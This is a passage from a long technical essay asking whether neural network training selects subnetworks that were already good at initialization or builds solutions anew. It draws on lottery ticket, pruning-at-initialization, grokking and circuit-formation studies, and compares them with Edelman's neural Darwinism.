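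Practical networks seem to change the functions their neurons compute. Another commenter noted that the linear models generally perform somewhat worse than real networks, even on fairly easy problems. The linear models also cannot explain feature learning, in which neurons come to respond to new patterns such as parts of objects, because each neuron in these models always computes the same function.

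The stability experiments support the same conclusion. If the linear formula held throughout training, the usual training losses would form a single bowl in weight space, with no barrier between two solutions, so two copies of a network trained on the data in different random orders would be linearly connected from initialization. Since Frankle and colleagues found this only in LeNet, their larger dense networks must have left the range in which the formula holds.

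The sign changes in ResNet-50 are further evidence, since a weight that changes sign has moved by more than its initial size. Signs persist more in very large transformers, so their weights may stay closer to their starting point. But a weight can grow tenfold without changing sign, so persistent signs don't show that the movements are small enough for the formula to hold.

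## Does choosing the mask do the work of learning?

Nearly every mask that works well comes from a search that uses the training data. On the selection view, this search finds a subnetwork that was already good. On the construction view, it builds the solution by removing weights, much as ordinary training builds one by adjusting their values. Both sides can accept the same accuracy figures and still disagree about how much of the solution was in the random weights and how much the search put into the mask.

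### Masking as a form of training

Pruning a weight sets it to zero and freezes it there while the rest of the network trains. Zhou and colleagues separated these two effects by freezing pruned weights at their initial values instead. This clearly lowered accuracy in their small networks, though it should have made little difference if the pruned weights simply didn't matter. The exception was at high sparsity, where so many zeros leave few working connections.

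Training seems to have already been shrinking most of the weights that pruning removes. Under IMP, a weight that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 is likely to be removed, and setting it to zero continues that decrease. A weight that grows from 0.2 to 0.7 survives but is reset to 0.2. The mask therefore reproduces much of the shrinking that happened in training but none of the growth.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. These networks matched ordinary tickets when few weights were pruned and outperformed them when many were. Results improved again when surviving weights that had moved towards zero also restarted from zero. As a control, they set the same number of pruned weights to zero at random, which did worse. Zeroing the pruned weights that had moved away from zero did worse still,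 even compared with freezing every pruned weight at its initial value.

The toy network of four weights shows how much a mask can do. Suppose SGD trains it in very small steps to return $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. The two weights on the route through neuron A barely move, from 0.9 and 1.1 to about 0.91 and 1.10. On the route through B, the incoming weight shrinks from −0.6 to 0 and the outgoing one from 0.8 to 0.53. Magnitude pruning then removes B's incoming weight. The resulting mask, applied to the original random weights, gives $0.99x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so masking alone achieves almost the same result as training. If the task were to return $3x$ for positive inputs, training and pruning would produce the same mask, but the masked random network would still return $0.99x$, because a mask can't enlarge a weight.

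Part of the learning in a winning ticket happens when the mask is chosen, and the rest happens when the ticket is trained. With a supermask, the weights are never trained, so all the learning happens when the mask is chosen.

### Counting the information in a mask

Information theory offers a way to measure what a search puts into a mask. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the training data $\mathcal D$ reduces uncertainty about the mask $m$. A mask chosen without looking at the data has none. They define a subnetwork's effective parameter count, leaving out logarithmic factors, as

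$$p_{\text{eff}}\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}\,\|m\|_0\ +\ I(m;\mathcal D)$$

The first term is the expected number of weights kept, and the second is the mutual information. By this count, a ticket found by IMP may not be very sparse, because its mask acts like many extra yes-or-no parameters.

Their theorem concerns a network $f$ trained on $n$ examples, each with $d$ input numbers:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

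Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, $\epsilon$ is how far the training error lies below $\sigma^2$, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the steepest rate at which the output changes with the input. $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", again ignoring logarithmic factors. A network that fits its training data this closely must be steep unless its effective parameter count is about as large as $nd$. A steep network is unlikely to generalize robustly, because small changes to an input can change its answer.

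The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that their labels contain noise that can't be predicted from the inputs. The inputs must come from a mixture of high-dimensional distributions, and any smooth function must stay close to its average on each of these distributions. The network's weights must be bounded, and its output must change smoothly as the weights change. Its training error must also be below $\sigma^2$, which requires it to have memorized some of the noise.

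The proof relies on the correlation between a network's outputs and the noise it memorizes. A smooth function chosen before seeing the data will barely correlate with that noise. One chosen after seeing the data can correlate more strongly, but only to the extent that the choice depends on the data, and mutual information limits that dependence.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke give an extreme example in which all the learning consists of choosing a mask. They take one layer of random neurons, so wide that every training example almost matches the incoming weights of some neuron. A bias of −0.8 keeps that neuron silent on all the other examples. With a mask that keeps only these $n$ neurons, the network memorizes the training set. Choosing them takes information proportional to $nd$, far more than the number of neurons kept. This is selection in Jerne's sense, because each neuron already responded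 to its example before the mask was chosen, but all the information specific to the training set is in the mask.

For a real network, counting the possible masks gives an upper limit. The masked random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet kept 30 percent of its 69 million weights. With $H_2$ again standing for binary entropy, its mask contains at most

$$\log_2\binom{N}{0.3N}\ \approx\ N\,H_2(0.3)\ =\ 69{,}000{,}000\times 0.88\ \approx\ 61\text{ million bits}$$

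or about 7.6 megabytes. ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels, each one of 1,000 classes, come to at most 13 million bits, so the mask has room for all of them nearly five times over. How much information about the data it really contains is unknown, and some of that may be useless, because many masks give almost the same function.

The mask can carry more information per surviving weight as networks become sparser. It can carry at most 2.9 bits per surviving weight when 30 percent of the weights remain, 5.7 bits at 5 percent and 8.1 bits at 1 percent.

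This calculation weakens one of the better arguments for selection. Ramanujan and colleagues found better subnetworks of the same size in wider random networks, as we would expect if having more candidates makes it easier to find a good one. But choosing from more candidates always takes more information, so the mask can also contain more information in a wider network. Choosing one million weights out of two million takes up to 2 million bits, and choosing one million out of four million takes up to 3.2 million. The gain in accuracy could come from the better candidates, the longer description, or both.

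### What the experiments measured

Computing mutual information exactly is possible only in tiny networks. Kumar, Luo and Sellke did it for networks with 21 parameters trained on six examples. Masks made during or after training had more mutual information with the data than masks made before training. The researchers put little weight on this result, because at high sparsity such small networks lose entire layers.

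In larger networks, subnetworks from IMP memorized more noise than equally sparse ones from methods that prune before training. The tests used 30 random points with random labels, averaged over 250 networks, and noisy versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment, the correlation between a network's outputs and the label noise rose during training, fell when IMP pruned the network, and rose again in the next round. The correlation collapsed when about 10 percent of the weights remained. Pruning in rounds may work by repeatedly removing weights and then letting training store information in those that remain.

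These results fit the theory but don't establish it. IMP subnetworks might memorize more just because they are easier to train. The theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for smooth fitting, so storing arbitrary facts about the data in a mask wouldn't help. It also doesn't cover large language models, which mostly see each training example once and so don't memorize noise in the required sense.

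The amount of information in a mask isn't enough by itself, either. When Gadhikar and colleagues combined a learned mask with new random weights, the network did only about as well as one with a random mask. The learned mask's information about the data was of little use without weights whose signs matched it. A search therefore finds a combination of mask and weights, and both sides can cite this as support.

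### Trying to choose the mask before training

If good subnetworks stand out at initialization, a program should be able to identify them with little computation, without training the dense network. Researchers have proposed several methods for doing this. Most score each initial weight $w$ and remove the weights that score worst.

- SNIP takes a batch of training data, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, and scores each weight by $|g\,w|$, an estimate of how much the loss would change without it.
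- GraSP tries to preserve the gradients themselves. It multiplies $g$ by the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss and removes the weights with the highest $-w\,(Hg)$.
- SynFlow uses no data. It makes all weights positive, feeds in an input of ones, and adds up the outputs to get a total $R$. The score is $\left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}\,w\right|$, which measures how much the paths through a weight contribute to $R$. It removes the lowest-scoring weights over 100 rounds.

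The toy network shows how such scores can go wrong. Suppose the task is again to return $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, and the batch contains $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The route through A is nearly right, so changing it hardly affects the loss, and each of its weights gets a SNIP score of 0.005. The route through B is wrong, so its weights get 0.115. SNIP would remove the useful route and keep the harmful one, because its scores don't distinguish weights that lower the loss from weights that raise it. SynFlow scores A's weights at 0.99 and B's at 0.48, so it keeps the right route here, but it would also keep A if B were the right one.

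*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with ordinary magnitude pruning at the end of training. The table gives the smallest share of weights each method could keep and still reach the dense network's accuracy. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network | Random pruning | SNIP | SynFlow | Magnitude pruning after training |
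|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 41% | 41% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-18 (TinyImageNet) | 80% | 10.7% | 21% | 3.5% |

For ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, all the early methods fell short of full accuracy at every sparsity where random pruning did. Magnitude pruning after training reached full accuracy with 26.2 percent of the weights in ResNet-20 and 32.8 percent in ResNet-50. No early method was best in every case, and removing the smallest initial weights often worked as well as using more elaborate scores.

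### Shuffling the mask within each layer

Frankle and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which weights the early methods kept. They shuffled each mask within its layers, keeping the same number of weights in each layer but choosing their positions at random. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new random values for the initial weights made no difference to accuracy. Either change reduces accuracy when the mask comes from a trained network.

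The useful part of these masks was therefore the share of weights they kept in each layer. For magnitude pruning, even that share came from how programs initialize weights, using a different spread for each layer. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, removing the smallest weights worked no better than random pruning. With GraSP, keeping the weights it ranked worst gave the same accuracy as keeping those it ranked best.

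SynFlow sometimes improved after shuffling because it tends to remove whole neurons. When a neuron loses one connection, fewer paths run through its remaining connections, so their scores fall. SynFlow removed 52 percent of the neurons in VGG-16 this way, compared with 11 percent for SNIP.

Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling a mask or drawing new weights barely changed the mix of large and small values among each layer's surviving weights. Random pruning of the whole network changed it three to six times as much in most cases. They present this as only a partial explanation of the immunity.

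The poor results are partly due to when the scores are computed. When Frankle and colleagues trained the dense network for a while before computing them, accuracy slowly improved for every method except GraSP, and shuffling began to hurt. In ResNet-20, a mask taken from the end of training worked well with the weights from step 1,000, but magnitude pruning during training didn't produce an equally good subnetwork until step 25,000. So at step 1,000 the network already contained a subnetwork that would train well, but the sizes of the weights weren't yet enough to identify it. This supports the claim that good subnetworks exist early, and also the claim that choosing one takes information from much later in training.

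### Pruning at initialization in 2025 and 2026

Networks pruned before training still reach lower accuracy than dense ones. According to *ZO-SAM* (2026), a dense ResNet-50 reaches 78.42 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. With 10 percent of the weights remaining, SNIP reaches 73.14 percent and GraSP 73.28, and with 2 percent remaining both fall to about 62 percent. Tscheschner and colleagues also found that, in active learning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow did moderately worse than dense training, though clearly better than random pruning. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) attributes the shortfall to choosing weights before anyone knows how each one's importance will change during training.

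Others question whether these methods only set the share of weights kept in each layer. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, analysed networks with one hidden layer as their width grows without limit. In that limit, random and magnitude pruning thin out all connections evenly, while SNIP and GraSP keep more connections from inputs with large values and to neurons that strongly affect the output. SNIP and GraSP therefore use data to choose features, but only by favouring certain inputs and neurons. Which of their individual connections survive still depends only on the sizes of the random weights. The result may matter little in the networks Frankle and colleagues tested, where shuffling would have destroyed any such preference but did no harm.

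Arora and Teuscher argue that scoring each weight separately fails because the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. Their own method, Concrete Ticket Search, gives every weight a probability of being kept and adjusts all the probabilities together on training data while the weights stay frozen. In a ResNet-20 with 1.4 percent of its weights, the best version reached 80.3 percent accuracy, close to the 80.9 percent of IMP with rewinding. SynFlow reached 70.2 percent, SNIP 67.7 and GraSP 62.6. Concrete Ticket Search and IMP had an advantage in this comparison because they used weights that had already been trained for 3,000 steps.

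One version of the search ran directly on the random weights, so it tests selection more directly. Shuffling its masks or drawing new weights made the subnetworks worse, especially at high sparsity. So the individual random weights matter, but finding a good combination of them took a long search through the data. A search after early training can be shorter. One reached 79.0 percent with only 20 passes through the data, so finding a good mask doesn't always require training the dense network to the end, though Kumar, Luo and Sellke suggest it might.

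Some recent work applies pruning at initialization to networks whose weights have already been trained. Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi (2025), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer*, pruned pretrained vision models before fine-tuning them. Pruning with data from one task also preserved performance on other tasks, which they attribute to the extensive pretraining. In language models, *Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model cut from a trained larger one beats a model of the same size that starts from random weights, given equal further training. The advantage shrinks as more of the larger model is removed, and disappears when about 19 percent of it remains.

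### If a network contains everything

John Wentworth objects to the selection view because a good mask can exist even in a network that contains nothing useful. In the discussion of his 2021 post, he imagines a network in which many connections join every pair of neurons, with each weight half the previous one. To get a weight of 0.375 from connections of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, a mask keeps the last two. Its entries are then 0, 1, 1, which match the digits after the point in 0.011, the binary form of 0.375. Masking can turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons, but only because choosing the mask amounts to writing down the weights. Wentworth concludes that pruning "does a whole bunch of optimization work", and that describing it as picking a winning ticket is misleading.

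The existence theorems imply that a large random network can contain close copies of every network of a given size, good and bad, so the presence of the target network explains little about learning. The mask that selects it must also hold at least about as much information as the target's weights, so the random network doesn't reduce the information that learning has to supply.

The forum user Vaniver replied that Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple picture is. Vaniver argued that each connection in a random network belongs to many subnetworks, some good and some bad, and that its gradient roughly measures how much it contributes to the good ones compared with the bad. SGD would then have something to select on even if no single neuron recognizes dogs. This is a reasonable account of how selection could work, but it fits equally well if the gradients are building a solution that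 none of the subnetworks contained.

A supporter of the selection view has a stronger reply, that all selection adds information through the choice. If an antigen selects one of a million kinds of antibody, that choice supplies about 20 bits, and the body gains information about the antigen. Immunologists still say that the antibody existed beforehand. Showing that a mask contains information about the data therefore refutes only a careless version of the selection view, in which the random network already contained that information.

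But if any informative choice counts as selection, then so does all learning on a computer. With 32 bits per weight, a network of 69 million weights has $2^{2.2\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and ordinary training ends at one of them. We wouldn't normally say that training merely selected that setting from a repertoire. Choosing a mask through 61 million separate yes-or-no decisions is much more like ordinary training than like picking one antibody out of a million.

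The claim is more than a redescription of learning if choosing a good candidate takes far less information than specifying a solution from scratch. Gan and Isola's random search meets this condition for pretrained language models. Picking the best of 5,000 randomly altered copies takes about 12 bits, and the winner is often measurably better at the task. The same kind of search failed around untrained weights.

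## Does ordinary training develop subnetworks that were ahead at the start?

Claim (c) is Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that SGD itself finds and develops subnetworks that start out well. Even a perfect method of searching for masks would not settle it, because ordinary training never searches for a mask. Testing the conjecture requires tracking particular parts of a network while the rest trains too.

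### Prediction, tracking and removal

Researchers can test the claim with three kinds of experiment. They can rank the parts of a network at initialization and compare the ranking with the trained network. They can follow the parts through training to see whether early leaders increase their lead or new leaders emerge. Or they can weaken a leading part before training and see whether another takes its place.

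Training counts as selection only if the leading subnetwork's share of the output grows, so correctly predicting which subnetwork will finish ahead is not enough to show selection. In the toy network with two useful routes, A and C, A started and finished ahead, but both routes grew by the same factor, so A's share of the output stayed at 77 percent. If A were missing from the start, C would learn to return $3x$ alone, so A's lead affected how much each route contributed but not whether the network could learn the task.

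Researchers more often remove parts of a network after training, which doesn't show what would have developed if those parts had been missing from the start. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) recounts that when researchers disabled some attention heads, the separate attention units in a transformer, backup heads took over, and that later layers can also compensate for missing ones. Those backup heads had developed while the main heads were present.

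### Near-codes in networks that learn logic

Bebchuk and Shavit trained small networks on logical formulas made of several clauses, each with four variables. The output should be on when all four variables of at least one clause are on. A hidden neuron can help detect a clause by giving positive weights to that clause's four variables. Neurons that count against the output instead have one positive and three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call these sign patterns codes, and measure how far a neuron is from a code by counting the weights that have the wrong sign or are too small.

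Each combination of a neuron and a clause is a place where a code could form. In a dense network with 32 hidden neurons, 39 percent of these places started within one wrong weight of a code. Of the places that had a code after training, 59 percent had started that close. Places that started near a code were roughly twice as likely as other places to end with one. This is direct evidence for claim (c), because it comes from the ordinary training of a dense network. But the advantage was modest, and about four in ten of the final codes formed in places that had not started near one.

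Distance predicts the outcome only partly, and tracking the places through training helps explain why. One neuron can carry codes for several clauses, and these codes interfere with each other. Many places that started close to a code did not end up with one, mostly on crowded neurons. Other places looked unpromising at first but quickly acquired codes, some of them after competing codes had disappeared elsewhere. So what happens to a place depends on the other places as well as on its own starting weights.

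Bebchuk and Shavit also made tickets that kept half the weights of the hidden layer and restarted from their initial values.

| Network | Accuracy | Dense network's codes recovered on the same neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 77.1% | – |
| Ticket | 76.7% | 53% |
| Random mask, same number of weights | 73.6% | 20% |

Many of the remaining codes reappeared on other neurons. In one run, a neuron would have ended up with four codes, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes rather than a fixed set of neurons. This fits the intermediate view better than the selection view, but it is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems. The formula determines which codes are useful, so two networks that learned the same formula could build the same family of codes even if neither had inherited anything relevant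 from its random weights.

The mask also contributes. Before training, 37 percent of all places were near a code under both the ticket's mask and the random one. But among the places that later acquired codes, 69 percent had started near one under the ticket's mask, compared with 55 percent under the random mask. The ticket's mask put near-codes where they would be useful because it came from a network that had already learned the formula.

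### Features that researchers can rank early, but not at the start

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, investigated when a feature's later quality becomes predictable. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed.

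To score a feature, Yang took the 100 words or word pieces that activated it most strongly and found their most common part of speech. The feature's purity is the share of those 100 that belong to that part of speech. A feature that responds only to verbs has a purity of 1, while 100 randomly chosen words would give about 0.22. The table shows the rank correlation between the features' purity at each step and their final purity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

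| Training step | Share of training completed | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 464 | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

At the start of training, the ranking had almost no predictive value, but by 5 percent of the way through it was useful, though far from decisive. The 10 percent of features with the highest purity at that point ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10 percent. The correlation stayed between 0.26 and 0.41 when Yang varied the number of features from 256 to 8,192.

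This pattern supports selection among candidates that exist early in training, but not among candidates present at initialization. It doesn't rule out some influence of the initial weights, because purity may be a poor measure of a feature that has barely started to form. In Yang's theory, each feature's direction depends partly on random initial differences, so a better measure might predict more. The experiment also concerns the autoencoder's features. The language model had already finished training, so the result doesn't show when its circuits became predictable.

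### Which of three circuits wins

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied competition between circuits inside a transformer. They focused on induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If "Alan Baker" appears in a text and "Alan" appears again later, an induction head can predict "Baker". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records which word came before each position, and the later head uses that record to find the match.

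A transformer can also memorize that "Turing" usually follows "Alan". In a two-layer model, Musat and colleagues found that memorization developed first and slowed the induction head. Once the model has memorized the common pairs, examples that follow them produce almost no error, and so almost no gradient. If a share $f_r$ of the examples use words too rare to memorize, and a share $f_v$ of the rest break the usual pairing, the induction head's gradient shrinks to about

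$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former size. With both shares at 10 percent, that is 19 percent. Here the data determine how much one circuit holds back another.

A model with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction head through three different circuits. Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of the matching step in two of these circuits and recorded which circuit formed during training.

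| Layers used by the winning circuit | Strong initial matching steps that favour it |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | its own |
| 1 and 3 | that of the circuit in layers 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | its own and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 |

Initial size alone therefore doesn't determine which circuit wins. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from the strength of its rival in layers 1 and 2. Musat and colleagues say the two circuits cooperate because they use the same step in layer 1, so strengthening one can help the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. When it starts strong, it holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which can let the circuit in layers 1 and 2 win.

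This is close to a removal test. Weakening one circuit at the start can lead the model to learn the task with a different one. The initial weights determine which circuit this model ends up using, but ranking the circuits by initial strength would often predict the wrong one.

Musat and colleagues also trained the two-layer model while forcing its weights back onto four directions after every step. Three directions were for the induction head and one was for memorization. Learning followed nearly the same course as in normal training. They describe these directions as a winning ticket, but each direction combines many weights in fixed proportions, so no mask could produce it. The directions also follow from the structure of the task, so the experiment doesn't show that the random initial values favoured them. The theory behind the experiment assumes an attention-only transformer with some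 weights held fixed.

A small early lead in performance can also decide which of two circuits a network ends up relying on, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), this can happen if the network learns which circuit to rely on faster than it develops the circuits themselves. Near the point where the outcome changed, some models developed an induction head and others memorized, depending on the random seed, with few in between.

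### Whether tickets learn faster

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, tested tickets in a setting where the right answer is known. One network, the teacher, generates data from four hidden patterns, and another, the student, has to recover them. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a student with eight hidden units, twice as many as it needs.
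2. Pick the four units whose weights grew largest.
3. Return these units to their initial values and train them alone.
4. Train a control with four new random units and compare its progress.

The ticket learned faster at first, but the other student caught up and recovered the patterns equally well. Thériault attributes the catching up to the training method, which adds random noise to the weights and so eventually erases the effect of the starting point. The ticket's greatest lead was smaller when the four patterns were slightly correlated.

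The units that learned fastest had barely matched the teacher's patterns at initialization. Their advantage seems to have come from their position in the loss landscape, as Thériault suggests, and not from already resembling the solution. This supports claim (b), that some subnetworks train well from the start. It supports claim (c) only indirectly, because the ticket trained alone and its units were chosen using the results of the first training run.

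### A task where the initial weights pick the winner

The strongest case for prediction from initialization comes from modular addition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed a regular wave over the numbers 0 to 22, at one of 11 possible frequencies.

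Such waves are useful because multiplying two of them can turn a pair of numbers into their sum. Suppose a neuron's weight for the number $x$ is $\cos(\omega x+\phi)$, where $\omega$ is the frequency and the phase $\phi$ shifts the wave sideways. If the neuron adds the weights for $x$ and $y$ and squares the result, the square includes

$$2\cos(\omega x+\phi)\cos(\omega y+\phi)=\cos\big(\omega(x+y)+2\phi\big)+\cos\big(\omega(x-y)\big)$$

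The first term on the right depends only on $x+y$, as the task requires. The neuron's outgoing weights also form a wave, and they match this term best when the wave's phase $\psi$ equals $2\phi$. The other term is noise that cancels when many neurons with different phases add their outputs.

Before training, every neuron contains all 11 frequencies, because any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves. He et al. prove that these frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest gap between $\psi$ and $2\phi$ grows exponentially faster than the others until only it remains. Unlike route A in the toy network, this early leader greatly increases its share.

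This is selection in a strict sense, because the candidates are fixed at initialization and researchers can apply the selection rule before training. But the useful waves didn't depend on a lucky draw, since every possible draw contains them. The draw determines which neuron ends up with which frequency. No single neuron can do the addition, and the network's accuracy depends on having neurons at all 11 frequencies with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues found that this arrangement emerged during training when the network had enough neurons. Their proofs assume neurons that square their inputs and very small initial weights, though the experiments used ordinary ReLU neurons. The main experiments also trained on all 529 pairs of numbers, leaving none to test generalization.

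### Competing circuits in delayed generalization

When a network learns such a task from only some of the pairs, it may memorize them quickly and get the rest right only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Grokking is useful for testing claim (c) because the memorizing solution and the general one appear at different times.

Several explanations of grokking involve competition between circuits. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a 2023 study of sparse parity, in which a network must tell whether an odd number of a few relevant inputs are on. A large, dense subnetwork first fits the training data without generalizing, but a sparse subnetwork later takes over and reproduces the full network's predictions by itself. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) recounts a similar explanation,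 in which the memorizing circuit develops faster but the general one gets the same result with smaller weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, then gradually favours the general circuit.

Yang's experiments show how much the timing of generalization depends on weight decay. A small transformer learning addition modulo 97 memorized its training pairs within about 300 steps at each setting in the table. The table gives the average step at which it generalized.

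| Weight decay | Step at which the network generalized |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0 | not within 50,000 steps |

From the same kind of random start, the network could therefore reach the general solution early, late or not at all. Even if that solution had an advantage at initialization, the advantage was not enough without continued weight decay.

*MINAR* (2026), which examines networks that learn to carry out algorithms, found that their final sparse circuits formed during training rather than existing from the start, hidden by a memorizing circuit. In one case, a circuit that generalized appeared by epoch 1,000 but was much larger than the final one. It needed the extra weights, which were not left over from memorization, and a penalty on large weights later condensed it into a smaller circuit. In another case, the smallest circuit didn't appear until about epoch 18,000.

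Jeong, Kim and Hwang went further in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) and changed what the network had available at the start. Their main task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects and name the resulting rearrangement. There are 120 rearrangements, so the network represents each input in a space of 120 dimensions. They calculated from the rules of the task alone which 16 dimensions the smallest general solution needs. They call these the target subspace and measure a network's alignment as the share of its input weights' total squared size that lies in this subspace.

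Ordinary networks started with an alignment of about 0.133, the value expected by chance (16/120), and ended with a median of 0.905. In 20 runs, all the networks had memorized the training pairs by step 400, but they generalized at a median step of 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues confined the weights to the target subspace from the start, generalization came at step 150.

They then tried removing the target subspace. In one version, the network could represent only whether each rearrangement was even or odd. From this it could work out whether the answer was even or odd, but 60 rearrangements are even and 60 are odd, so it could be right at most one time in 60, however long it trained. This shows that the general solution needs the target subspace. But the test removed every route to that solution rather than just one favoured candidate, so it doesn't show whether a different candidate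 could have taken its place.

A better start also shortened the delay. Jeong and colleagues offer an explanation in which a head start compounds. If alignment $\alpha$ grows at a rate $c\,\alpha^{1+p}$, the time it takes to rise from its initial value $\alpha_0$ to a threshold $a$ is

$$T=\frac{\alpha_0^{-p}-a^{-p}}{c\,p}$$

which falls as $\alpha_0$ rises. They assume this rate of growth and do not derive it from the training rule. They also nudged networks towards the target subspace during training, which brought generalization forward, while equally large nudges towards a random subspace had little effect.

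Networks can therefore benefit from being ahead at the start, but the ordinary ones here began at chance and moved most of their input weights into the target subspace during training. This favours the construction view. Selection could still play some part, because two target subspaces of the same size fit the task equally well and the initial weights could influence which one a network ends in.

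Tickets can transfer the result of this process to a new training run. Bebchuk and Shavit cite work by Davies and colleagues, who found that sparse subnetworks taken from the generalizing phase greatly shorten the delay, though these masks also come from a trained network.

### How far the toy results carry

Good starting candidates are common in Bebchuk and Shavit's networks partly because a code has only four signs. For the code with four positive weights, 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns, almost a third, have at most one wrong sign. If a useful feature depended on 100 signs, a random pattern would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching at least three quarters of them. A large network has more candidates, but probably not enough to make up for this if its features depend on precise combinations of thousands of weights. Near matches could still be common if many different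 combinations would work equally well.

The frequencies in modular addition are an even more favourable case, because every neuron always contains all of them. No comparable list exists for the features an image classifier needs. Features that detect fur or wheels depend on the data and on what earlier layers have learned, so later layers cannot have them until the earlier layers have developed.

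SGD noise also makes prediction harder in standard image classifiers, because copies of a network such as ResNet-20 that train with different noise reach the same minimum only if they split after about 3 percent of training. Yang's features became predictable at a similarly early stage, which fits the idea that training creates candidates quickly and then selects among them. But the two experiments measured different things, and a shared minimum doesn't show that training has already selected particular circuits.

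The best predictions also came from tasks in which researchers knew what to look for. Bebchuk and Shavit could search the initial weights for codes, He and colleagues could search them for waves, and Musat and colleagues could list every possible induction head. For an ordinary classifier or language model, researchers usually identify circuits only after training. To test claim (c) in these models, they would need to trace such a circuit back to its initial weights, weaken it before training, and compare the result with that of weakening an equally large random set of weights.

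## Comparison with Edelman's selection of neuronal groups

Jerne had asked whether learning in the brain might be selection. Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the immune system before he turned to the brain, argued that it is. His theory specifies what varies, what selects among the variants and whether new variants keep appearing, so it helps show which kinds of selection an artificial network could share with a brain.

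### Two repertoires

Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, begins by asking how animals of the same species all develop its typical behaviour when their brains differ in fine wiring far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine. In Edelman's theory, selection acts on this variation. The unit of selection is the neuronal group, a set of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons.

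Selection has two overlapping stages. During development, neurons divide, migrate, grow and withdraw branches, and often die. Genes influence these processes but do not specify each connection, so every region of the brain develops many groups of neurons with different wiring, which Edelman calls the primary repertoire. Experience then strengthens some synapses, the connections between neurons, and weakens others, without changing the anatomy much. Groups that helped to produce useful behaviour become more likely to respond when similar signals return, and these groups form the secondary repertoire. Edelman's account of consciousness also requires reentrant signaling, a continuous two-way exchange between groups. The results about lottery tickets and supermasks have no bearing on this requirement.

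The theory has had limited adoption, according to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), but some recent work resembles it. The paper cites Dragoi's 2023 proposal that networks in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, start out ready to produce certain patterns of activity, which experience then selects and modifies.

The strength of a synapse is the nearest thing in a brain to a weight, and the second stage of Edelman's theory consists of changing those strengths. Training can therefore change a network's weights and still be selection in Edelman's sense. A supermask leaves every weight unchanged, which is a stricter condition than the theory requires. The theory requires "differential amplification", in which some variants gain strength relative to others, whereas natural selection works through differences in reproduction.

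The replicator equation, a standard model of evolutionary competition, makes the condition precise:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of variant $i$, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. A variant gains share only if its fitness is above average. In the toy network with two useful routes, A and C, neither route gained share, so training selected nothing. In He and colleagues' modular addition networks, a single frequency came to dominate each neuron, a clear case of differential amplification.

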